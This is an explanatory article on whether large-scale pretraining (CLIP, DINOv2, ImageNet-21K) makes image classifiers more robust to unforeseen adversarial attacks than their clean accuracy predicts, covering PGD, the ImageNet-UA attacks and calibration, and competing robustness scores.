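# Does larger-scale pretraining make image classifiers more robust to unforeseen attacks than their clean accuracy predicts?

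## Pretrained classifiers, unforeseen attacks and the question to be settled

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers mostly test classifiers on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 labels, about 1.2 million training images and a separate validation set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered validation images that a classifier labels correctly. Robustness is how well it labels images that have been altered, especially those altered on purpose to cause errors. Classifiers that were first trained on very large image collections often label altered images more accurately than older classifiers do, even when their developers did not prepare for that kind of alteration. They are also more accurate on unaltered images, and the open question is whether their gain in robustness is larger than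 their higher clean accuracy predicts.

### How the classifiers learn

Most of these classifiers are either convolutional neural networks or Vision Transformers (ViTs), which are also neural networks. A convolutional network, such as the widely used ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, typically 196, and processes them as a sequence.

Pretraining means training a network on one collection of images before using it for another task. A developer can then fine-tune the network, which adjusts all its weights on labelled images from the new task, or freeze it and fit only a linear classifier on its features, the list of numbers it computes for each image. Pretraining scale is the number of images used in pretraining. It differs from model size, the number of parameters, though the two have tended to grow together.

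The most direct form of pretraining is supervised training with more images and more labels. ImageNet-21K, which some papers call ImageNet-22K, is the full collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, with 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, describe it as rather untidy. Some classes have fewer than ten images, and a picture of a chair may be labeled "chair" or "furniture". They still found that pretraining on it worked better than pretraining on ImageNet-1K across many tasks, for small mobile networks as well as large ones.

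*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learn from captions instead of labels. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Each batch held 32,768 pairs. This "contrastive" training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can then classify ImageNet pictures without any ImageNet training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class ("A photo of a dog."), turns the sentences into vectors, and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50. When Radford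 and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, accuracy rose to 85.4%. The same pretrained network can therefore have two clean accuracies nine points apart, so any comparison of its robustness with its clean accuracy has to specify which classifier was used.

Meta's DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is self-supervised, meaning that it learns from images without labels or text. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on a different crop of the same image, and also to match the teacher's output on patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Oquab and colleagues selected the 142 million training images from a pool of 1.2 billion web images by searching for those that resembled pictures in curated datasets, including ImageNet-22K and the ImageNet-1K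 training set. The training data therefore depends on ImageNet, even though the method uses no labels. They trained only the largest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, from scratch, and trained the smaller ones to imitate it.

Masked autoencoders are also self-supervised, but they can raise clean accuracy without additional data. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of each image's patches, trained a network to fill in the missing pixel values, then discarded the part that predicts pixels and fine-tuned the rest. A ViT-Large trained from scratch with labels on ImageNet-1K reached 82.5% clean accuracy. With masked pretraining on the same images, it reached 84.9%, and the larger ViT-Huge reached 87.8%.

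Pretraining has kept growing in scale. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to DINOv2 with 6.7 billion parameters. The core of its training data is 1,689 million images, curated from a pool of roughly 17 billion. That is about twelve times as many images as DINOv2 used, and the model has about six times as many parameters. The training method also changed. Siméoni and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two later CLIP-style models, were trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

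### Attacks and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, while keeping it close to the original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this under evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a trained model, rather than poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training.

An attack must be limited in how much it can change an image, since otherwise an attacker could paste a cat over a dog. The usual limit is a maximum size ε for the change, as measured by an Lp norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the most common case, the L∞ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. An ε of 4/255 therefore allows each value to change by up to four steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a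 few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp limits match real threats badly, but defend them because they are precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness.

What the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most send the model images and read its answers, and NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between. White-box tests are more informative, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less.

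The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it as the basis for both its tests and its defence. PGD tries to increase the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's score for the right label falls. With an L∞ limit, the loop runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
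2. Run the image through the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign gives the direction in which a small change to that pixel would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any pixel value that has gone beyond the limit back to it. If ε is four brightness levels, a pixel that began at 100 and has now reached 105 goes back to 104. This is the projection.
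5. Return to step 2 with the altered image.

In symbols:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label and Π is the projection. Taking a single step of size ε gives an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) used 50 steps of about one brightness level each for ImageNet classifiers, with an ε of 4/255. A pixel can reach this limit in four steps, so the remaining steps can be used to find a better combination of pixel changes within it.

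Much of the trust in PGD rests on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. But they used small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The errors PGD finds are real, but it can miss others, so accuracy under PGD can overstate the true figure but not understate it.

Adversarial training defends a network by attacking the current batch of images at each training step, then adjusting the weights so that the network classifies the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find weights that minimize the largest loss that any permitted change to an image can produce.

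### Unforeseen attacks and two kinds of suite

A good score against the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. An unforeseen attack is a change to an image that leaves the correct label the same, aims to cause an error, and is of a kind the model's developer did not train against. The same distortion can therefore be unforeseen for one network but not for another. For a network without any adversarial training, even plain L∞ PGD is unforeseen. Test suites for this kind of robustness mostly contain more unusual distortions, such as snowflakes, wood-grain rings, warping and overlaid patterns.

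Some suites optimize the alteration against each model. ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses white-box access to run PGD on the settings of an effect, such as the intensity of each snowflake, rather than on the pixels, as ordinary PGD does. Each classifier is therefore tested on its own set of images, the most damaging ones the search found for it.

Other suites use the same altered images for every classifier. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, built theirs at Google from 22 "obfuscations" that resemble the tricks people use to get forbidden pictures past content filters. They left out any manipulation that requires the tested model's predictions. The images are still not perfectly neutral, because the team tuned the strength of the obfuscations on one large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining data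 may also contain images that resemble an alteration the developer did not foresee. CLIP did comparatively well on one obfuscation that looks fairly natural, and Stimberg and colleagues suspect that similar pictures were among its 400 million pretraining images.

Everyday changes to an image are even less like an attack, because nobody makes them to cause an error. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports how far JPEG compression and similar changes shift the features of CLIP and DINOv2. The test needs no labels, so it measures the stability of the features, not accuracy.

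Results on fixed images do not carry over to optimized ones. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on their own effects, with settings that were either random or optimized. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of the images correctly with random settings and 1.6% with optimized ones. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training under an L2 limit scored 43.2% and 13.9%, so the ordinary network was ahead in the first test but behind in the second. However, scores on optimized suites also depend on how well the search worked on each network, and a network whose gradients mislead the search will look more robust than it is.

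### What a higher score can mean

In an invented example, model A classifies 76% of clean images and 10% of attacked images correctly, while model B, which is newer and pretrained on far more data, classifies 81% and 20% correctly. B leads by 5 points on clean images and by 10 under attack. Subtracting the first lead from the second gives B 5 points of extra robustness only if each additional point of clean accuracy predicts one additional point under attack.

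The subtraction assumes that a point of clean accuracy ordinarily brings one point of accuracy under attack. There is no particular reason why it should. In this example accuracy under attack starts near the floor and has most of the scale left to climb, while clean accuracy has much less room. What one needs is the going rate among comparable classifiers without the large-scale pretraining. If A is typical of them, the verdict on B depends on that rate:

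| Points under attack per clean point | Predicted score for B under attack | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −5 |

We can't estimate the rate from A and B alone, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points. A also may not be typical. If it is unusually weak under attack for its clean accuracy, B will look good by comparison even if B is ordinary. The last column shows effective robustness, which is the accuracy under attack beyond what a line through a stated set of baseline models predicts.

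Discussions of pretraining and robustness often fail to separate three claims. The weakest is that pretrained models score higher under unforeseen attack. Kaufmann and colleagues write that "scale, data augmentation and pretraining improve robustness", and Stimberg and colleagues conclude that pretraining on larger datasets can help against obfuscations a model has not seen before. A table of scores is enough to support this claim. But the Vision Transformer that did best on Stimberg and colleagues' obfuscated images was also the best of the tested models on ordinary ImageNet, so clean accuracy alone could explain its higher score.

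The claim that pretrained models score higher under attack than their clean accuracy predicts is a stronger one. Testing it requires the baseline models. A high score is not enough to establish it and, strictly speaking, is not even necessary. For example, a zero-shot CLIP model with 76% clean accuracy could score lower under attack than a rival with 87% and still score higher than its own clean accuracy predicts.

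Testing whether the pretraining data caused the gain requires changing the data while holding the architecture, model size and training recipe fixed. The best-known comparisons do not do this. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP held up much better than ImageNet-trained models on new kinds of photographs, but noted that this might be due to the large and varied dataset or the language supervision, rather than the absence of ImageNet training. Kaufmann and colleagues compare two generations of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, at equal size, but the newer generation adds both self-supervised pretraining and a new normalization layer, and its clean accuracy is also higher.

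The causal claim can be true even if pretrained models are no more robust than their clean accuracy predicts. More data might raise clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together, following the usual trend between the two. The data would then have made the classifier harder to fool, which is enough for a developer who wants only that. But the developer could have expected the same protection from any other way of reaching the same clean accuracy.

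## Choosing the attacks and fixing their strength

Whether a classifier does better under attack than its clean accuracy predicts depends partly on the attacks and how strong the tester makes them. For example, a few faint snowflakes barely lower any classifier's accuracy and a blizzard makes them all fail, so neither test separates a robust classifier from one that is merely accurate. The ImageNet-UA paper has two very different versions. The 2019 version, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, set each attack's strength with a calibration procedure. The 2023 version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, added many new attacks and gave each one three fixed strengths.

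### How ImageNet-UA builds an attack

Each attack in the 2023 version is a function A. It takes an image x and a list of numbers δ, and returns the altered image x′:

x′ = A(x, δ), where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Kaufmann and colleagues call the numbers in δ latent variables. They are the settings of the effect, and ε limits how far the attack can change them. Depending on the attack, the limit is on the L∞ or L2 norm of these settings instead of the pixels. Ordinary PGD on pixels fits the same formula, where A adds δ to the image.

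The function A must be differentiable, so that a small change in a setting produces a small, computable change in the picture. PGD can then backpropagate the loss through the classifier and A to the settings, which it steps and projects as it would pixels. Using the gradient makes the search much more effective. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%. The starting values of δ are random but have little effect on the results. Across five random seeds, the average scores of two ResNet-50s varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less.

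The Elastic attack, for example, warps the picture. Its settings specify a small arrow for each of the 224 × 224 pixel positions.

1. Start with random arrows within the limit ε.
2. Smooth the field with a Gaussian blur, so that neighboring arrows point in roughly the same direction. In the 2019 version the blur covered 25 × 25 positions.
3. Build the warped image by giving each pixel the value found where its arrow points. If the arrow at position (100, 60) is (1.5, 0), the new pixel takes the original value at (101.5, 60). No pixel sits there, so the attack interpolates between the two neighbors. If their brightness levels are 80 and 120, the new value is 100.
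4. Classify the warped image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the arrows. This is possible because of the interpolation: lengthening the arrow from 1.5 to 1.6 changes the new value smoothly, from 100 to 104.
5. Move the arrows a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull them back if they have gone beyond ε, and return to step 2.

Kaufmann and colleagues took only one of the eight core attacks, Elastic, from earlier work. The JPEG and Pixel attacks lower image quality. The JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode small patches of the image, then decodes the result. Pixel divides the image into blocks and averages the color within each one, with the strength of pixelation set separately for each block.

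Four more attacks lay a pattern over the image. Snow adjusts the intensity of individual flakes, and Gabor adjusts the sparse points from which it generates patches of wavy noise. Kaleidoscope scatters randomly colored polygons, then adjusts the color inside them and the lightness of the pixels on their borders. Wood overlays concentric rings computed from sin(√(x² + y²)), where x and y are coordinates in the image, and adjusts the formula's inputs. Glitch, the last of the eight, turns the image gray, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the color channels separately within each bar.

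Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight core attacks from a set of nineteen because they were varied and worked against models of different sizes. Developers can tune their defenses on the other eleven, which include blur, fog and whirlpools, and keep the core attacks for the final test. But the core attacks are not eight independent pieces of evidence. In the 2019 version, networks that did well under Gabor also tended to do well under Snow, although the two effects look nothing alike.

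### The 2019 calibration

Each attack has its own units for ε, so equal values do not mean equal strength. In 2019, Kang and colleagues measured an attack's difficulty by how well a network could do against it after adversarial training on that attack. They used ResNet-50 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The researchers first trained networks against each attack at a series of sizes, doubling the size ε each time. At the smallest size, εₘᵢₙ, the trained network's accuracy under attack had to stay within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reached on clean images. They stopped at εₘₐₓ, where the trained network's accuracy fell below 25% or people could no longer recognize the images. To match the difficulty of the plain L∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 brightness levels, they then picked the six sizes of each attack whose accuracies had the smallest total difference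 from the L∞ accuracies.

The results for four of the attacks show how well the matching worked. Each accuracy is the best that any ResNet-50 adversarially trained against that attack achieved, with ε in brackets.

| Size | L∞ | Gabor | Elastic | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 84.6% (ε = 1) | 84.0% (ε = 6.25) | 85.9% (ε = 0.25) | 85.8% (ε = 128) |
| Second | 82.1% (ε = 2) | 79.8% (ε = 12.5) | 83.2% (ε = 0.5) | 83.8% (ε = 256) |
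| Third | 76.2% (ε = 4) | 79.8% (ε = 25) | 78.1% (ε = 2) | 79.0% (ε = 512) |
| Fourth | 66.9% (ε = 8) | 66.2% (ε = 400) | 75.6% (ε = 4) | 68.4% (ε = 2048) |
| Fifth | 40.1% (ε = 16) | 44.7% (ε = 800) | 57.0% (ε = 8) | 67.9% (ε = 4096) |
| Largest | 12.9% (ε = 32) | 14.6% (ε = 1600) | 22.5% (ε = 16) | 64.7% (ε = 8192) |

The Gabor attack shows why attack strengths had to be matched. Doubling its ε from 12.5 to 25 did not change accuracy, whereas doubling the L∞ limit from 16 to 32 lowered it by 27 points. The procedure skipped Gabor sizes 50, 100 and 200, and accuracy at the six remaining sizes stayed within 5 points of the L∞ profile. Fog matched the profile poorly, with a trained network still scoring 64.7% at the largest size, presumably because people stopped recognizing the images before the network began misclassifying them. Even after calibration, Fog is therefore a much weaker attack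 than Gabor at the top of its range.

The calibration used adversarially trained networks because attacks don't reach their full strength against ordinary ones. PGD can fool an ordinary network with a slight alteration, so the image may look almost untouched even when ε is large. OpenAI's summary of the 2019 version shows a photograph of an espresso maker that the same strong attack distorts far more when the network is well defended. Elastic is an exception because it visibly warps images even for undefended networks.

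The procedure required adversarial training, which took at least 192 GPU-hours per network, compared with about one for an evaluation. Kang and colleagues therefore published the sizes and accuracies for others to reuse, along with a script for calibrating new attacks.

### The fixed strengths of 2023

The 2023 version dropped the matching to L∞ and gave each attack a low, medium and high ε. Kaufmann and colleagues' headline score, UA2, is the unweighted average of accuracy under the eight core attacks at medium ε. The last column of the table comes from a test in which people labeled images attacked at medium strength.

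| Attack | Norm | Low ε | Medium ε | High ε | PGD steps | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L∞ | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | 80 | 93.4 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Wood | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 80 | 91.4 |
| Glitch | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 90 | 80.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 90 | 93.0 |
| Pixel | L2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Snow | L2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 100 | 90.0 |
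| Gabor | L∞ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 100 | 93.4 |

These values cannot be compared directly with those in the 2019 table. For example, 0.25 was the smallest Elastic size in 2019 and the medium one in 2023, but it capped each arrow separately in 2019 and the length of the whole list of settings in 2023. The 2019 attacks also pushed each image toward one randomly chosen wrong label, while the 2023 attacks aimed for any wrong label, which is easier to achieve.

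The human test checks that the attacks preserve the label. Kaufmann and colleagues showed four raters each image, asked them to pick the right label from several options or mark the image as too corrupted, and took the majority vote. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and, by the published average, on 91.2% of attacked ones. (The eight figures in the table average slightly less, 90.8%.)

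Human accuracy was unusually low on Glitch, at 80.2%. Raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous, so most of the loss came from people declining to answer rather than naming the wrong object. Glitch is one of the eight attacks averaged in UA2, so a classifier that lost the same 15 points on Glitch as people did would lose only about 2 points on UA2.

The test leaves some doubt about the other attacks. The raters marked 4.2% of the clean images as corrupted or ambiguous but only 0.6% of the JPEG ones, so these rates are noisy or depend on which pictures people saw. Kaufmann and colleagues also do not say which network they attacked to produce the images. If it was undefended, the raters probably saw milder distortions than the same attacks produce against a robust classifier, and the labels may be less reliable for the models that score best.

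### What happens at the wrong strength

At an ε of zero, accuracy under attack is the same as clean accuracy, and a very weak attack comes close to that. At the other extreme, every ordinary classifier scores zero. The JPEG attack does both, depending on whether PGD optimizes its settings or leaves them random. Kaufmann and colleagues tested four networks both ways on 1,000 images:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | JPEG, random settings (%) | JPEG, optimized settings (%) |
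|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 0 |
| ViT-Small | 78.5 | 78.0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 82.1 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Swin-Small with L∞ adversarial training | 71.1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

With random attack settings, the scores closely track clean accuracy. A large pretrained model would rank first just because it is more accurate on clean images, and the adversarially trained Swin, a type of Vision Transformer, would wrongly rank last. With optimized settings, the Swin scores clearly higher than the three ordinary networks, but those three are indistinguishable even though their clean accuracies span 7 points.

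Effective robustness is hard to measure with an attack so strong that every baseline model scores zero. The line fitted to the baselines is then flat and predicts zero at any clean accuracy, so a new model that scores 10% appears to have 10 points of extra robustness. Some of those points may simply reflect the model's higher clean accuracy, an effect that an attack this strong hides among the baselines. They may also appear because the attack's search failed on the new model.

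At medium strength, older networks score close to this floor on ImageNet-UA. The standard ResNet-50 scores below 1% on six of the eight core attacks, and Elastic and Wood account for nearly all of its 1.6% average. Comparisons that use ResNet-50 as the baseline therefore show little about how much accuracy on those six attacks rose with each point of clean accuracy.

Testing too narrow a range of strengths can also hide a failure. In the 2019 version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang and colleagues tested a network that had been adversarially trained against L2 distortions. The network held up well under small Elastic distortions, which suggested that the training had carried over, but large ones showed that it had not. Testing only the small sizes would have suggested that the network was robust to warping in general.

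Leaving out the small sizes leads to the opposite mistake. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the team deliberately cut the weakest Elastic attacks from their results. Training against other attacks then seemed to give almost no protection against Elastic, although the full results showed that it protected against weak warping. The team also removed the weakest L1 attacks and the strongest L∞ and L2 attacks. Those cuts alone made L1 look like the strongest of the three.

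The choice of network on which to tune the strengths can bias a comparison too. Suppose, as an invented example, that networks A and B have opposite weaknesses:

| | Blur, ε = 4 | Blur, ε = 8 | Warp, ε = 4 | Warp, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Network B | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Classifiers A and B are equally robust overall. But a designer who strengthens each attack until A's accuracy falls to 10% will choose blur at strength 4 and warp at strength 8, where A averages 10% and B averages 40%. If the designer tuned the attacks on B instead, A would lead by the same 30 points.

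Which of two attacks is harder can depend on the network. At medium strength, a ViT-Base with L∞ adversarial training scores 47.2% under Wood and 8.1% under Kaleidoscope, while DINOv2's ViT-Large scores 39.7% and 46.2%. Weakening Kaleidoscope until it was as easy as Wood for the ViT-Base would widen the gap between the two attacks for DINOv2. The 2019 calibration used only ResNet-50, and Stimberg and colleagues tuned their obfuscations on a pretrained ResNet, so both could favor architectures with different weaknesses.

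One way to avoid floor and ceiling effects is to give each model its own ε. For its L∞ tests, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) used the ε at which the best attack reduced each model's accuracy to about 50%. This works well for comparing attacks, but not for comparing classifiers' accuracies, which are all about 50% by design. One could instead compare the ε needed to bring each classifier to that accuracy.

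A more general remedy is to plot accuracy against ε over a wide range. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) favor such curves over a score at a single ε. Carlini and colleagues add that the curve should continue until accuracy reaches zero. An attack with no limit on distortion can always succeed, if only by turning the picture into one of something else, so a curve that levels off above zero indicates that the tester misapplied the attack.

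*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach furthest for unforeseen attacks, with nine types at 20 strengths each. To compare strengths across types, Dai and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 against every attack and used its error to measure difficulty, much as in the 2019 calibration. The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, because running 180 attacks on ImageNet would take too much compute.

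For ImageNet classifiers, the low, medium and high strengths of ImageNet-UA give three points on such a curve. If a pretrained model beats its predicted score at both low and medium strength, that is much better evidence of extra robustness than beating it only at medium, where many of the older models used for comparison already score near zero.

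## Turning accuracies into one score

Testing a classifier on eight attacks at three strengths gives 24 accuracies. Researchers usually combine them into one score, and the formula they choose can change which of two classifiers looks more robust. It also affects how much the score depends on clean accuracy. An optimized attack rarely corrects a classifier's mistakes, so a network's accuracy under attack can't go much above its clean accuracy, whether that is 87% or 56%.

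### Dividing by a reference network

The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA adds up a model's accuracies at the six calibrated strengths of an attack A, then divides by the accuracies of networks trained to resist that attack. The result is the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

ATA, the Adversarial Training Accuracy, is the best accuracy any ResNet-50 reached at that strength after adversarial training against A. For Gabor, the six ATA values add up to 369.1. Suppose a hypothetical network scores 60%, 30% and 10% at the three weakest strengths and zero at the others. Its accuracies add up to 100, which is about 27% of 369.1, so its UAR is 27.

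The overall score, mUAR, is the plain average of the UARs for six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Kang and colleagues left out L∞ and L2 because developers commonly train against them.

The division makes hard and easy attacks more comparable, but it doesn't separate robustness from clean accuracy. On any one attack, the denominator is the same for every model, so a model with twice the total accuracy has twice the UAR. The denominators only change how much each attack counts in mUAR. The reference accuracies add up to 356.2 for JPEG and 449.6 for Fog, so a point of accuracy under JPEG counts about 26% more than a point under Fog.

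A much larger pretrained model therefore keeps all the advantages of its size and data. Kang and colleagues tested two copies of ResNeXt-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, one of them pretrained on about a billion images. The copy with the extra data had a clean accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 95.9% for the other, and an mUAR of 19.0, compared with 13.4. Undoing the normalization gives average accuracies under attack of about 13.1% and 9.2%, which is the same relative lead of 42%.

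The reference networks were also weaker than the ResNeXts. Kang and colleagues trained them from scratch on ImageNet-100, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 86.7% clean accuracy. The ResNeXts had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the team ignored their scores for the other 900. A UAR of 100 means that a network does as well as a ResNet-50 trained against that attack, so a stronger network can score above 100. If the ResNeXt with the extra data lost no accuracy under attack, its UAR would be 130 on Fog and 164 on JPEG.

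One could instead compare the large model with an adversarially trained copy of itself. This would measure how close the model comes to the robustness it could reach with adversarial training, and would probably give it a lower score. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping the ResNet-50 values for every architecture so that scores stay comparable.

Higher clean accuracy could raise UAR a great deal, since ten extra points at every Gabor strength would add 16 to the score. It made little difference among ordinary networks in 2019, because most of them failed at all but the weakest strengths. SqueezeNet, a very small network, had 84.1% clean accuracy and an mUAR of 12.8, while the ResNeXt without extra data had 95.9% and 13.4. Adversarial training can raise mUAR while lowering clean accuracy. The best L2-trained ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 50.7 and a clean accuracy of 76.8%, while the ordinary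 ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 14.0 and a clean accuracy ten points higher.

### Dividing before averaging

*MultiRobustBench*, the CIFAR-10 benchmark with 180 attacks, also uses adversarially trained references, but divides separately for each attack and strength. Its average competitiveness ratio (CR) for a model h is:

CR = 100 × the average over all P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

P is one attack at one strength, and acc*(P) is meant to be the accuracy of the best possible defense against it. Nobody knows that figure, so Dai and colleagues used the average accuracy of three ResNet-18s that they trained against P. They chose ResNet-18 because it is efficient to train. As with UAR, a larger network can beat these references, so the score also reflects gains from better architectures.

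Dividing first gives the strongest attacks much more weight. In the 2019 calibration, the JPEG reference accuracy was 85.0% at the weakest strength and 1.1% at the strongest. Under UAR, one point of accuracy at either strength adds 0.28 to the JPEG score. Under CR's method, it would add 0.20 at the weakest strength and 15 at the strongest. A model would therefore gain 15 points under CR's method if the attack's search failed on one image in a hundred at the strongest strength.

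Dai and colleagues object that mUAR weights all attack types equally and so may still depend on how hard each type is. This objection is only partly convincing, because UAR already divides the accuracy for each type by that type's own reference. The main difference between mUAR and CR is how they treat weak and strong versions of the same attack. CR also includes the unattacked images as one of its 181 conditions, so clean accuracy has a direct weight of only about 0.6% in the average, but it also affects the scores under weak attacks.

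*Adversarial Frontiers* takes its reference from the tested models themselves rather than from networks trained for each attack. For each image, it finds the size of the smallest distortion that fools each model and keeps the largest of these sizes. These values define an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve of accuracy against ε, divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. This avoids choosing a single ε, which matters because all ten ImageNet models in the test moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking when ε varied. But the curve starts at clean accuracy, so an image that a model gets wrong without any attack adds nothing to that model's area. The index also covers only Lp attacks, and adding a strong model to the pool can lower every other model's score.

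### Change across attack strengths

Dai and colleagues' other measure, the stability constant, shows how sharply accuracy can change between attacks of similar difficulty:

L = the maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

The difficulty s(P) is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained against P. P₁ must be either no attack or an attack the developer used in training, at no more than its training strength. P₂ can be any attack in the benchmark whose difficulty is within 3 points of P₁'s. If their difficulties differ by 2 points and the model's accuracy differs by 30 points, the slope is 15. The constant is the steepest such slope, so lower is better.

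Published values range from 1.75 to 5,823. The very large ones probably come from pairs of attacks with nearly equal difficulty, since dividing an accuracy gap of 58.23 points by a difficulty gap of 0.01 gives exactly 5,823. One such pair can therefore determine the result.

This measure isn't very useful for CLIP or DINOv2. For a network without adversarial training, P₁ can only be the unaltered image, so the constant compares clean accuracy with accuracy under attacks that are almost as easy as no attack. The value of 1.75 came from such a network, and it fell to zero when Dai and colleagues narrowed the allowed difficulty gap to 1 point. A network that guessed at random would also score very well, because its accuracy would hardly change.

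### The plain average, and a ranking that reverses

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA has no reference networks. Its score, UA2, is a plain average:

UA2 = [Acc(JPEG) + Acc(Elastic) + … + Acc(Gabor)] / 8

A point of accuracy counts the same on every attack, so the attacks on which models' accuracies differ most have the most influence on the ranking. The score also includes the full effect of clean accuracy, because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly after the attack, and models almost never do so for images they misclassified before it.

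Two networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested show how much this matters. One is a large ConvNeXt-V2 pretrained on ImageNet-22K, and the other is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained under an L2 limit of 5. The last two columns show each accuracy divided by the network's clean accuracy.

| | ConvNeXt (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ConvNeXt, divided by clean (%) | ResNet-50, divided by clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
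| Clean images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 100 | 100 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 39.7 | 0 | 71 |
| Elastic | 39.1 | 11.9 | 45 | 21 |
| Wood | 34.4 | 19.4 | 39 | 35 |
| Glitch | 21.4 | 12.2 | 25 | 22 |
| Kaleidoscope | 16.1 | 0.3 | 18 | 1 |
| Pixel | 15.5 | 9.7 | 18 | 17 |
| Snow | 4.0 | 15.4 | 5 | 27 |
| Gabor | 23.1 | 2.5 | 26 | 4 |
| UA2 | 19.2 | 13.9 | 22 | 25 |

The ConvNeXt's UA2 is 5.3 points higher than the ResNet-50's, but the ResNet-50 keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, about 25% against 22%. If it kept that same share at the ConvNeXt's clean accuracy, its UA2 would be 21.6, which is higher than the ConvNeXt's. The attacks' random starting values have too little effect to explain the reversal in ranking.

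The choice of attacks matters as much as the division. Even after dividing, the ConvNeXt is ahead on six of the eight attacks, and the ResNet-50 leads overall only because of JPEG. Without JPEG, the ratios would be 25% for the ConvNeXt and 18% for the ResNet-50. The networks have such different weaknesses that neither 22% nor 25% summarizes them well.

### What dividing by clean accuracy assumes

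The ratio is closely related to the attack success rate (ASR), which counts only the images that a model classifies correctly when clean:

ASR = (images right when clean but wrong after the attack) / (images right when clean)

Computing it exactly requires the model's answers for each image before and after the attack. With only the two accuracies, one can use an approximation:

ASR ≈ (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

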